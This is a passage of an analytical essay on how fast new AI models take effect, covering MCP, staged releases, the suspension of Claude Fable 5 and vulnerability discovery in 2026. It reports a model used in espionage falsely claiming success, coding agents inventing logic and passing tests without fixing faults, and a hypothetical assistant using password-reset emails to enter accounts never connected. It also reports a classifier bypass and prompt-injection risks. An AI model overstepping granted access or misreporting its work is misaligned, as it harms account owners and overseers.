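The standard also provides a common way to sign in. Agents in both experiments started with working credentials, so neither experiment measured how long it takes to obtain them. Without a standard, somebody may have to create a key for each service and store it where the harness can find it. Most people who want an assistant to read their calendar can't do this, though many engineers can.

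Sign-in still takes some work with MCP, as a mistake by Alier Forment and colleagues shows. In one harness's settings, they wrote a credential's name in a format that the harness didn't replace with the credential itself, so GitHub rejected every call from the MCP server. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, and only the agent's closing message revealed the cause.

Finally, a standard gives companies more reason to open their systems to AI, because one server can reach the users of every major assistant. According to Microsoft's article, Shopify had enabled MCP for millions of online shops by 2025. It is unclear how many companies would have kept their systems closed without a standard. Many already had public APIs, so MCP may have made the most difference to those that didn't.

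### Who deserves the credit

How much work a new model needs depends on the kind of integration. When a company only replaces the model in an existing application, MCP saves almost no work, because the work is in adjustment. A better model can reduce that work by needing less guidance and recovering from more of its own errors.

In programming, and in business systems with good APIs, gains in what AI can do now probably come mostly from more capable models rather than from standard tool protocols. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39% of Bechard and colleagues' tasks with ready-made MCP tools and 79% with one general tool, so with the general tool it did not need the ready-made ones. A clear list of tools probably helped more in early 2025, when models were worse at working out an unfamiliar API.

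MCP matters more for assistants that ordinary people connect to their own accounts. These users can approve a connection on a sign-in page, but few would create an API key or give a model a command line. If MCP disappeared, a programmer's agent could often go back to calling APIs directly within a day. An office worker whose assistant searches a dozen company services might have to wait months for someone to rebuild the connections, however good the newest model was.

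## Who decides when a new model may act

Even a company with every connection in place can't put a new model to work until the developer offers it and somebody lets the model use the company's accounts. Premise 5 is that the developer releases the model and the model inherits its predecessor's access. The claim about inheritance is mostly true, because credentials belong to applications and accounts rather than to models. Release is less certain. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their most capable models to selected organisations first, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw one model from all its customers three days after launch.

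### Staged releases in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
| June 12 | A US government order leads Anthropic to suspend both models |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
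| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| September 3 | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |
| September 8 | Astra becomes generally available on Amazon's cloud service |

Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped to offer similar ability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, which took about two months.

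On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, for the public. Mythos 5 went out without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to collect Fable's answers to train a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

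A new model's abilities can therefore reach different users on different dates. An accountant could use nearly all of Fable 5's ability on June 9, but Opus 4.8 answered most of a biologist's questions about biology.

OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company at first limited access to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. Microsoft's cloud service also began with a limited program. Five days later, Amazon's customers could use the model, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

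At launch, the general version of Astra would review code for security problems and repair them, but it would not write a program that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for approved defenders in the following weeks. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions while it works. If the monitoring system flags an action as possibly unauthorized, it can pause the task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user has reviewed the action. In applications that use Astra through the API, the task stops.

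These dates leave out the time each model spent inside its developer's company before anyone else could use it, so they show only part of the release delay.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic received the order, an export control (a rule on which foreigners may receive a technology), at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

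The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had phrased requests in a way that got past the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the code demonstrating the exploit.

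If those tests are right, the suspension denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has said much less about its reasons. The original letter gave no details of the security concern. When the models returned, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

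Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt. It also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a clear legal process.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that, with the classifier in place, the model's score on a software engineering test fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults from the monitoring data of running systems, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On professional tasks such as legal and financial work, the score barely changed (43.6% before and 43.3% after).

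The episode partly counts against Premise 5, because Fable 5 was available for only three of the first 22 days after launch. But for those three days, before the order came, anyone could use it with whatever tools they had connected. A check before release would have prevented this. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models before broad release. This could lengthen the release delay unless the government's tests run alongside the company's own.

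### What safeguards cost on ordinary work

Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, also passed flagged work to an older model, Opus 5. Zapier found that Opus 5 handled 260 of Fable 5.1's 657 tasks on AutomationBench, or about 40%. Tasks completed with Opus 5's help count towards Fable 5.1's score of 31.4%.

That is far more than the 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported for Fable 5. The models and their classifiers differ, but task length probably matters too. If a task takes 20 turns and each turn has an independent 2.5% chance of triggering a classifier, the chance of at least one trigger is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A classifier that rarely interrupts a conversation can therefore interrupt a large share of long tasks. Since these tasks involve sales records and support cases, not hacking or biology, many of the triggers were probably false alarms.

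Opus 5 completes 26.9% of AutomationBench tasks on its own. If it succeeded at the same rate on the 260 tasks it handled for Fable 5.1, it completed about 70 of them. Fable 5.1's score amounts to 206 completed tasks, so it would have completed the other 136 itself, or 34% of the 397 it attempted without help. If it would have done equally well on the 260 that Opus 5 handled, the fallback lowered its score by about 3 points. If the classifiers had blocked those 260 tasks with no fallback, the score would have been 136 out of 657, or 21%.

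The estimate assumes that the flagged tasks were as hard as the others and that Opus 5 did as well on them as it usually does. But Opus completed only the refused steps, and Fable then finished the task, so the true effect may have been different. Even so, falling back to an older model that is nearly as good limits what the system can do much less than a refusal does. The safeguards also didn't prevent the next large gain, which Fable 5.2 made with Anthropic's usual fallbacks switched on.

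### Withdrawing a model

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 everywhere because the model runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. On each pass through its loop, a harness sends the conversation to those computers and waits for the model's output. If the computers stop responding, the loop stops too, no matter how many tools the application has.

The effects on June 12 were immediate, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The programmer Simon Willison logged a last successful call to Fable 5, and the next ones returned a 404 ("not found") error. Vercel, whose gateway connects applications to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users. Google Cloud warns its customers that applications get a similar error when a provider retires an old model in the normal way.

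Withdrawing a model doesn't revoke the permissions of the applications that used it. An application's credentials for email and calendars would have stayed valid on the evening of June 12, and its programmers could have switched to Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. Work in progress might have been harder to recover. An agent that had cancelled a meeting but not yet booked the new one would have left the calendar that way until someone noticed.

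Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way. Its developer can delete the files from its own website, but other people's copies keep working. A government could order cloud companies to stop running the model, but private copies would be unaffected. Whoever runs the model can also easily leave out classifiers, since they are separate programs. A developer can still delay the release or try the model with selected partners first, but it can't reverse the decision after publication.

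After that, the remaining control lies with the service the application connects to. A bank or email provider can cancel the credentials of an application that misbehaves, but it usually can't cancel access for one model, because neither MCP nor A2A requires a request to identify the model that wrote it.

Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the disputed Fable 5 findings, may already have been impossible to recall. Moonshot published the weights of earlier K2 models, and if it also published K2.7's, it could not withdraw them.

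### What a user authorizes

Permission for an MCP server normally comes from OAuth, the system behind the "sign in with" pages on many websites. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps, which for an assistant connecting to an email account are roughly these:

1. The assistant's client sends a request without a credential. The email server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server, which issues credentials.
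2. The client identifies the application to the authorization server, usually by giving the web address of a file that describes the application.
3. The client opens a page in the user's browser. The user signs in and approves a list of scopes, such as reading and sending mail.
4. The browser passes a code back to the client, which exchanges it for an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
5. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the email server.

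The client has to name the server it wants the token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for a different one. A token is therefore valid for one application, one server and a set of scopes, usually on behalf of one user and for a limited time, but it isn't tied to a particular model. The authorization server may decline to issue a refresh token, so the user has to sign in more often, but that doesn't depend on the model either.

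If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse it and name the missing scope. The client can then send the user back to the approval page. The email server can also apply its own policy to each call, such as an hourly limit on how many messages an account may send. Both checks work the same way for every model.

Some servers skip this process because authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own computer takes its credentials from the computer's settings, often a key that someone pasted in once and may not have reviewed since.

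### The same email permission with a stronger model

Suppose the owner of a small company lets an AI assistant read and send email. On Monday, its model can summarize a conversation and draft a reply, but it loses track of longer tasks. Overnight, the assistant's developer replaces the model with a much better one.

On Tuesday, the token and its two scopes are unchanged, and the owner sees no new approval page. But the new model can read ten years of messages, work out which of 200 customers still owe money, write to each of them in the owner's style, and keep up the correspondence for weeks until they pay. The permission the owner gave on Monday already covered every one of those messages, but the old model couldn't have done the job. A small gain in reliability per step, which no scope measures, can decide whether a model finishes a long job.

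A more capable model could also get into accounts that the owner never connected. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link. With access to email and a browser, the model could use such a link to get into the company's account with a supplier. It might do this with good intentions, because its task required a document stored there and nobody had given it the password.

Outsiders also pose a danger. In a post on safety labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An assistant with all three can leak secrets through prompt injection, because models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Permission to read and send email is enough to provide all three. A stronger model may be harder to fool, but an attacker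 who does fool it can use it to carry out a more complicated theft.

It is hard to say whether the owner should have been asked again on Tuesday. Most model upgrades are improvements that users want, and another approval page would show them very little about what had changed. Still, the owner decided how much to trust the assistant based on what the old model could do.

### How automatic upgrades work

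Whether an application's model changes overnight depends on how the application selects it. Programmers can name an exact version, which stays the same until the provider retires it. They can instead use an alias, which is a name the provider can point to a newer version. An application that uses one of Google's aliases gets the latest stable version without a code change.

In practice, these aliases have moved less than that suggests, because their names include the model's generation. The alias gemini-2.0-flash pointed to gemini-2.0-flash-001 in a 2025 copy of Google's list and still did in May 2026. Programmers who wanted Gemini 2.5 had to request it by name, and Google advised them to test their most important features before switching.

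Even a cautious company can keep a hosted model only until the provider retires it. Google released gemini-1.5-pro-001 on May 24, 2024 and retired it exactly a year later, recommending gemini-2.0-flash as the replacement. An application that still relied on the old model would have stopped working.

People who use a finished product have less control. In ChatGPT's business and university plans, employees can choose a setting called "Instant", and the model behind it can change as newer ones arrive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Administrators normally seem to get a two-week preview of a new model before it switches on automatically.

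OpenAI made an exception for GPT-6 Astra. The model was off by default in these workspaces and did not switch on automatically after two weeks, and a previous decision to accept new models early did not apply to it. An administrator had to enable it for the whole workspace or for certain roles. This is a permission delay, and an unusual one, because administrators had to approve a particular model and not just an application. There seem to be no figures on how long they took.

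The control can also leave small gaps, because an employee with two roles can use Astra if either role allows it. An administrator who blocks Astra for the finance team might leave it available to a team member who is also in a group of early testers.

### Approval of individual actions

An application can also ask the user before each tool call. The protocol recommends this but leaves the decision to the application. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined what developers had chosen in 1,723 GitHub applications that use MCP servers and have at least ten stars. They worked out categories by hand on 50 of the applications, then had a language model read the relevant code in the rest. The model's labels matched theirs 98.3% of the time on those 50 and 96.5% on a later sample of 30.

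| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets users switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| Can stop and wait for approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither a switch nor an approval step | 20.0% |

In most of the applications, then, the model can run any enabled tool without asking the user. The user's decision to enable a tool still applies when the model changes.

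These figures count applications rather than people, so an obscure project counts as much as a popular one. The sample contains only projects with public code, which excludes ChatGPT and other products with private code. About a third of the projects are developers' tools or components for managing servers. The 37.2% also includes approval steps that users can turn off. For example, the desktop assistant 5ire asks whether to allow a tool once, always or never, and if a user chooses "always" for the email tool, every later model can use it without asking again.

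People understandably choose "always" to avoid approving each tool call. On AutomationBench in July, Opus 4.8 made about 35 tool calls per task. Someone who gave an assistant ten such tasks a day would have to answer about 350 approval requests, and would probably stop reading them. As models get better and people give them longer jobs, approving every call becomes less practical.

A sensible compromise is to ask only about risky calls. If a third of the calls change something, as on Atlassian's server, the 35 questions would fall to about 12. The application has to identify the risky calls, and MCP's optional labels can help. A tool's author can use them to declare whether the tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it interacts with the outside world.

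In his random sample of servers, Afsar found that 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had none of these labels. Among the well-known servers he picked by hand, 41.5% of tools had none. Developers seem to make the choice once for a whole server, since 72 servers had labels on every tool and 122 had no labels at all.

Under the protocol's cautious defaults, an application should assume that an unlabelled tool might destroy something, so it would ask for approval even before a harmless unlabelled tool looks up the weather. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the labels, applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults, and most trust any server the user has installed. Since the labels can also be false, the post recommends technical barriers for a firm guarantee, such as running the agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) or restricting its network access.

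### Changes for administrators

In June 2026, the MCP project finished an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Before this, each employee had to approve each server separately. Now an administrator can approve a server once in the company's identity provider, the system that handles employee logins. Employees then get access when they sign in, according to their existing groups and roles, without seeing an approval page. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and seven services supported it at launch, including Asana, Figma and Supabase.

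One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* had connected 2,000 employees in this way. If each of them used all seven services, the old method would have required 14,000 approvals, compared with seven decisions by an administrator. The extension removes much of the permission delay when a company adds a new tool. It also makes access easier to revoke, because administrators can use shorter-lived tokens and cancel an employee's access in one place.

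The extension does little to distinguish between models. Atlassian says its version, which began as a private test, lets administrators authorize ["approved clients like Claude"], so the approval covers the application and presumably any model Anthropic puts in it. The extension also controls connections but not what happens over them. InfoQ (2026) cites a developer's view that companies still need separate rules for sensitive actions.

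The July revision of MCP also made sign-in safer. Clients must now check which authorization server has answered, because an assistant that connects to many servers is more exposed to attacks that confuse it about this. They must also register again if a service moves to a different authorization server. The revision explains how to request refresh tokens and how to add a scope without losing earlier ones. Both make standing permissions easier to keep.

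*MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* (Smith, 2026) reports that, since November, people who build MCP tools can require human approval before risky actions. If a bank's own server requires approval before a transfer, that requirement should apply to a new model from its first day, just as it does to the old one. The application still has to send the approval request to a person and not let the model answer it.

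### When the permission delay disappears

| Situation | What someone must still approve |
|---|---|
| A provider replaces the model in an assistant that already has access | Nothing |
| An employer's workspace has the new model off by default | An administrator enables the model |
| The new model comes in a new application | Users or an administrator authorize each server |
| The new model can do a job that needs another scope | A user or administrator grants the scope |
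| The developer restricts the kind of work | The developer admits the user to a special program |

The first situation is probably the most common for people who use an assistant privately, and it is close to what Premise 5 describes. The permission delay is zero, and the application may not announce the change. Programmers who use a model through an API are in a similar position, but they usually decide when to switch.

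The delay is more likely to remain where the new model differs most from the old one. People tend to give an assistant only the access its current model can handle. If the old model often moved the wrong meeting, an office may have allowed it only to read the calendar. The new model might be able to manage the calendar well, but it can't make changes until someone notices the improvement and grants it edit access.

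## How long new models have taken to have effects

Premise 6, that people put a new model to use at once, was roughly true in 2026 of some hobbies and of the search for software flaws, but the effect on the wider economy was still small. Within about six weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, people had used it and its rivals to solve most of a well-known list of old ciphers. By November, open-source projects had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Effects seem to come fastest where one person can do the whole job, check it easily and finish it without anyone else's agreement. MCP made little difference in any of the fast cases.

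### Old ciphers

In 1809 Napoleon had a letter to one of his generals written in code, in about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Nobody had fully read it until Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, gave it to GPT-6 Astra. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026) reports that Church supplied one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, two jobs that usually need different specialists.

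Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). He spent some evenings going over the solution, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Astra reached Amazon's customers on September 8, and by mid-October Tomokiyo reported that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

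Astra doesn't account for all the solutions, since some solvers used Anthropic's models. Schneier (2026) reported on September 9, in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. Publicity about early successes may also have prompted other people to try.

Ciphers suit AI because a solution largely checks itself. A wrong key produces gibberish, while the right one produces sensible text from beginning to end. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how much text a solver needs before only one sensible reading remains:

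letters needed ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) / redundancy per letter

A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English has a redundancy of around 3.2 bits per letter, so 88 / 3.2, or about 28 letters, should be enough to identify the key. Many historical ciphers have far more possible keys and need more text, but a message of two dozen lines gives a solver a lot to work with. The cipher that Fable 5.1 reportedly solved is only two lines long, which leaves more room for a plausible but wrong answer, and a commenter on Schneier's post linked to a refutation.

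The letter to Napoleon's general was already in an online archive, and Church didn't need permission to work on it. Church thinks historians had left such ciphers alone because they had more important problems. The delay was therefore very short, but the consequences have been small so far.

### Rebuilding video games

A video game ships as machine code, which is very hard for people to read. Decompiling the game means writing source code that does the same thing, so that programmers can repair the game, change it or move it to another type of computer. Hobbyists often aim for a matching decompilation, in which the original compiler turns the new source code into a file that is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

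Teams of volunteers used to need years to reverse-engineer a game of moderate size. Decomp.dev, a website that tracked their progress, announced on October 15, 2026, 37 days after Astra reached Amazon's customers, that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as writing that models like Astra had broken the community side of the work. Anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a basic version of a game for a new platform.

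The 37 days came after a lot of preparation. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the projects in the news, and that AI was mostly finishing the last part. Programmers had also built good tools for taking programs apart and comparing the results. A new model can have an effect very quickly when people have already done most of the work.

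One project shows how much the automatic check matters. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month effort to rebuild a popular shooting game with AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. For the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game, and their version started up, showed its menu and loaded maps.

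The code was easy to read but wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed parts they judged unnecessary. Heumann's team had never defined what counted as correct, so the reviewing agent often accepted the justifications other agents had written in their comments. The team concluded that it needed a program to compare each rebuilt function with the original and return a pass or a fail. According to Tom's Hardware, 83% of the functions now match the original byte for byte.

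Without such a check, people can still publish quickly, but what they publish is worse. Decomp.dev's administrator complained that opportunists took unfinished projects and raced to release "barely-functional" versions. Counting new releases would have overstated the effect of new models.

### The surge in recorded software flaws

Publicly known software flaws receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by November 13. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

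The timing points the same way. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on April 7, and the main increases came two or three months later:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All newly disclosed flaws | 5,045 in January | 10,740 in August |
| Microsoft's monthly security advisories | About 100 before June | 1,415 in October |
| Serious flaws at 21 major organisations | Monthly record before April | Over 3.5 times that record in June |

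The figures for all flaws come from Google's researchers, and Greig (2026) reports them in *Google*. The security group Cisco Talos compiled the Microsoft figures, which Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The last row comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It limited its count to 21 well-known organisations to avoid unreliable reports, and warns that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the increase.

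It is hard to say how much of the surge came from Mythos. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. But that count leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, found in their own software with Mythos and fixed without crediting Anthropic. Other models may also have contributed to the surge, since many other researchers were using them.

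The surge may also be partly temporary. Talos expects the numbers to level off once AI has worked through old code. A new model that searches a program for the first time can find faults that built up over twenty years, but fewer will remain for the next search. An estimate of a model's lasting effect based on its first few months would then be too high, as it would with the list of ciphers.

### Why repairs take longer

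Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until somebody repairs it. Anthropic's public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), follows flaws in open-source software from discovery to repair. On November 2 it gave these figures:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Those that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
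| Flaws that Anthropic reported to projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that projects acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that projects repaired | 629 |

VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs, along with 4,866 flaws that projects had heard about but not fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic counts 629 repairs. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the figures differ because VulnCheck counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which a project has released a repair, even if the project never answered the report. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the truth.

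Repairs have sped up, but not nearly enough to keep pace with new reports. Coopersmith (2026) states in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that projects had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by May 22. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the projects repaired about three. At that repair rate, the 4,458 outstanding reports would take almost four years to clear, though this estimate is too pessimistic because many of the reports are recent and some describe flaws that aren't real or don't need repair.

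Human review is the bottleneck both before and after reports reach software projects. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. By then, Anthropic had sent thousands of unreviewed reports directly to projects that had asked for them. This moves the checking to the maintainers, who look after each project and are often volunteers.

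Maintainers can't take such reports on trust. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 19 of the first 34 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine were still awaiting a decision. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and is openly sceptical of Anthropic's project, but these figures come from Stenberg.

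Two comparisons suggest that the delay in repairing software is avoidable. Microsoft, which owns its code and employs the people who repair it, went from about 100 advisories a month to 1,415 in less than half a year. Cornelißen also runs a small AI search for flaws, which checks every finding and sends a reproducible demonstration with each report. Projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. Cornelißen is describing his own work, and the projects that received the reports may have been unusually responsive, but a maintainer can act faster on a report that somebody has already checked.

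Even a finished repair takes time to have an effect, since every organisation that runs the software still has to install it.

### Attackers

An attacker doesn't need the victim's agreement, and can tell whether an attack worked. One might therefore expect attacks to have grown at least as fast as discoveries, but most estimates show slower growth:

- The US government's list of flaws that attackers have used grew 37% faster than a year earlier, according to Talos, while published flaws rose 105%.
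- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds.
- VulnCheck found that attackers still use about 1.4% of published flaws. This sounds reassuring, but 1.4% of twice as many flaws is twice as many exploited flaws.

These groups' different definitions probably explain much of their disagreement. Attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) likewise reported that AI was helping researchers find flaws more than helping attackers exploit them.

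There are several possible reasons. An attacker needs only a few exploitable flaws and has little use for thousands. Defenders had Mythos first, and the public models have safeguards. Attacks can also go unnoticed for months, so the figures for 2026 may rise. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published patches, since comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal the original flaw. If so, releasing patches faster could give attackers more to work with, and how quickly users install them would matter even more.

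### How much MCP contributed

The best-known attack involving MCP came before all of these cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. MCP connected the agent to the group's tools, many of which were ordinary, publicly available security programs. Claude did most of the work, but people still had to check its results because it sometimes falsely claimed to have succeeded.

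MCP made the tools easier to connect, but it probably wasn't essential. Claude Code can run command-line programs directly, and a group able to organise such a campaign could presumably have written its own code to connect them.

In Heumann's similar project, agents used an official MCP server to operate IDA, a program that disassembles other programs. Heumann highly recommends the server. But the agents managed their task list through GitHub's command-line program and exchanged messages on the chat service Discord. The team tried other harnesses and found that the choice "barely mattered". Without the IDA server, the team would probably have lost some days of the three-month project.

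The other cases seem to have needed even less. Church gave the model an image and waited for text. Searching a program for flaws requires its code and somewhere to run it, which an agent with a command line already has. The sources credit better general-purpose models in all of these cases, and for the games they also credit an automatic check and years of groundwork.

None of the fast cases involved connecting an assistant to many people's accounts, which is where MCP helps most. MCP could save more connection work in offices, but other delays there are much longer.

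### The capability overhang

OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them. It refers to abilities that people could already use but don't, whereas the overhang in the forum essays described earlier was ability that models had no means of putting to use.

Suppose an assistant could handle 100 kinds of office task, but the staff have only thought to give it ten. The overhang is the other 90. If a new model can handle 120 and the staff keep giving it the same ten, the overhang grows to 110. The new model may do those ten better, but it does no new kinds of work.

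The overhang also makes it hard to measure how long a model takes to have an effect. If somebody in the office tries an eleventh task the day after the upgrade, the new model will seem to have made it possible, even if the old one could have done it. Earlier models may have been able to solve some of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list, but nobody had tried them. Running the old models on the same ciphers would test this.

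Measured gains across the economy are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large". Some real effects don't show up in economic statistics. Solving a cipher or rebuilding a game adds almost nothing to measured output, and repairing a flaw mostly prevents losses that nobody would have recorded. Still, if companies had made full use of each new model within weeks, economists would probably not be arguing about whether the gains exist.

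### Electric motors and co-invention

American factories were similarly slow to adopt electricity, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer had to arrange machines around a shaft, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order of the work. Owners whose old buildings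 were still sound had little reason to make this change quickly.

Putting a better model into an existing assistant is a bit like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the old belts. Most of the gain may come from redesigning the work, which a standard protocol doesn't do.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein (1996) called this further work "co-invention". They studied companies that could move from large central computers to networks of smaller ones. Companies with simple technical uses tended to move early, while those with complicated business systems moved more slowly. They had to rework their own software and procedures, which no computer maker could do for them. Lower machine prices did little to reduce this work.

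In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect people and institutions to set the pace of AI adoption, which they think will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The record on repairs fits this well, since Anthropic's models found possible flaws far faster than maintainers could decide which changes were safe to make.

### Whether agents can do the co-invention

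An obvious objection to comparing AI agents with electric motors is that an agent can help to redesign the office where it is used, which a motor couldn't do for a factory. Agents already write more than half of new MCP servers. They can also draft procedures, move records between systems and test a new arrangement before anyone relies on it.

This should shorten the adoption delay, but probably not remove it. Suppose a company needs twelve months to reorganise its invoicing, and 60% of that time goes on design and programming. If agents do that work ten times faster, it takes about 0.7 months instead of 7.2. The other 4.8 months of meetings, training and approvals stay the same however fast the agents are, so the total is about five and a half months.

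In Heumann's project, the agents divided up the work, tracked it and discussed it among themselves, which would have taken a volunteer team a lot of effort. But people spent much of the first month adjusting the set-up. They wrote rules and had the system remind the agents to reread them every hour. The agents also spent weeks producing code that looked good before people discovered that the project lacked a definition of success.

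Agents have had more trouble with repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. A repair counted only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

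Because Mierczuk and colleagues chose hard cases and stronger models have come out since, their result may understate what agents can do now, especially with simple flaws. It still shows why a maintainer may want to review an AI-written repair carefully even when it passes every test, and that review takes time.

People who already work with agents can change models quickly. In three months, Heumann's team used at least five models from two companies, often at the same time, with the same tools and tasks. Church and the other cipher solvers started using the newest models within weeks. However, these are enthusiasts who pay for their own subscriptions, and journalists wrote about them because they had done something new. Their experience shows how short the adoption delay can be rather than its usual length. A company whose staff must check a new model's work before relying on it will switch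 more slowly, even if connecting the model takes a minute.

### When effects come quickly

These cases suggest that a new model has effects quickly where one person can start alone, a program or another simple test can check the results, and nobody else has to agree. The table applies this hypothesis to each case.

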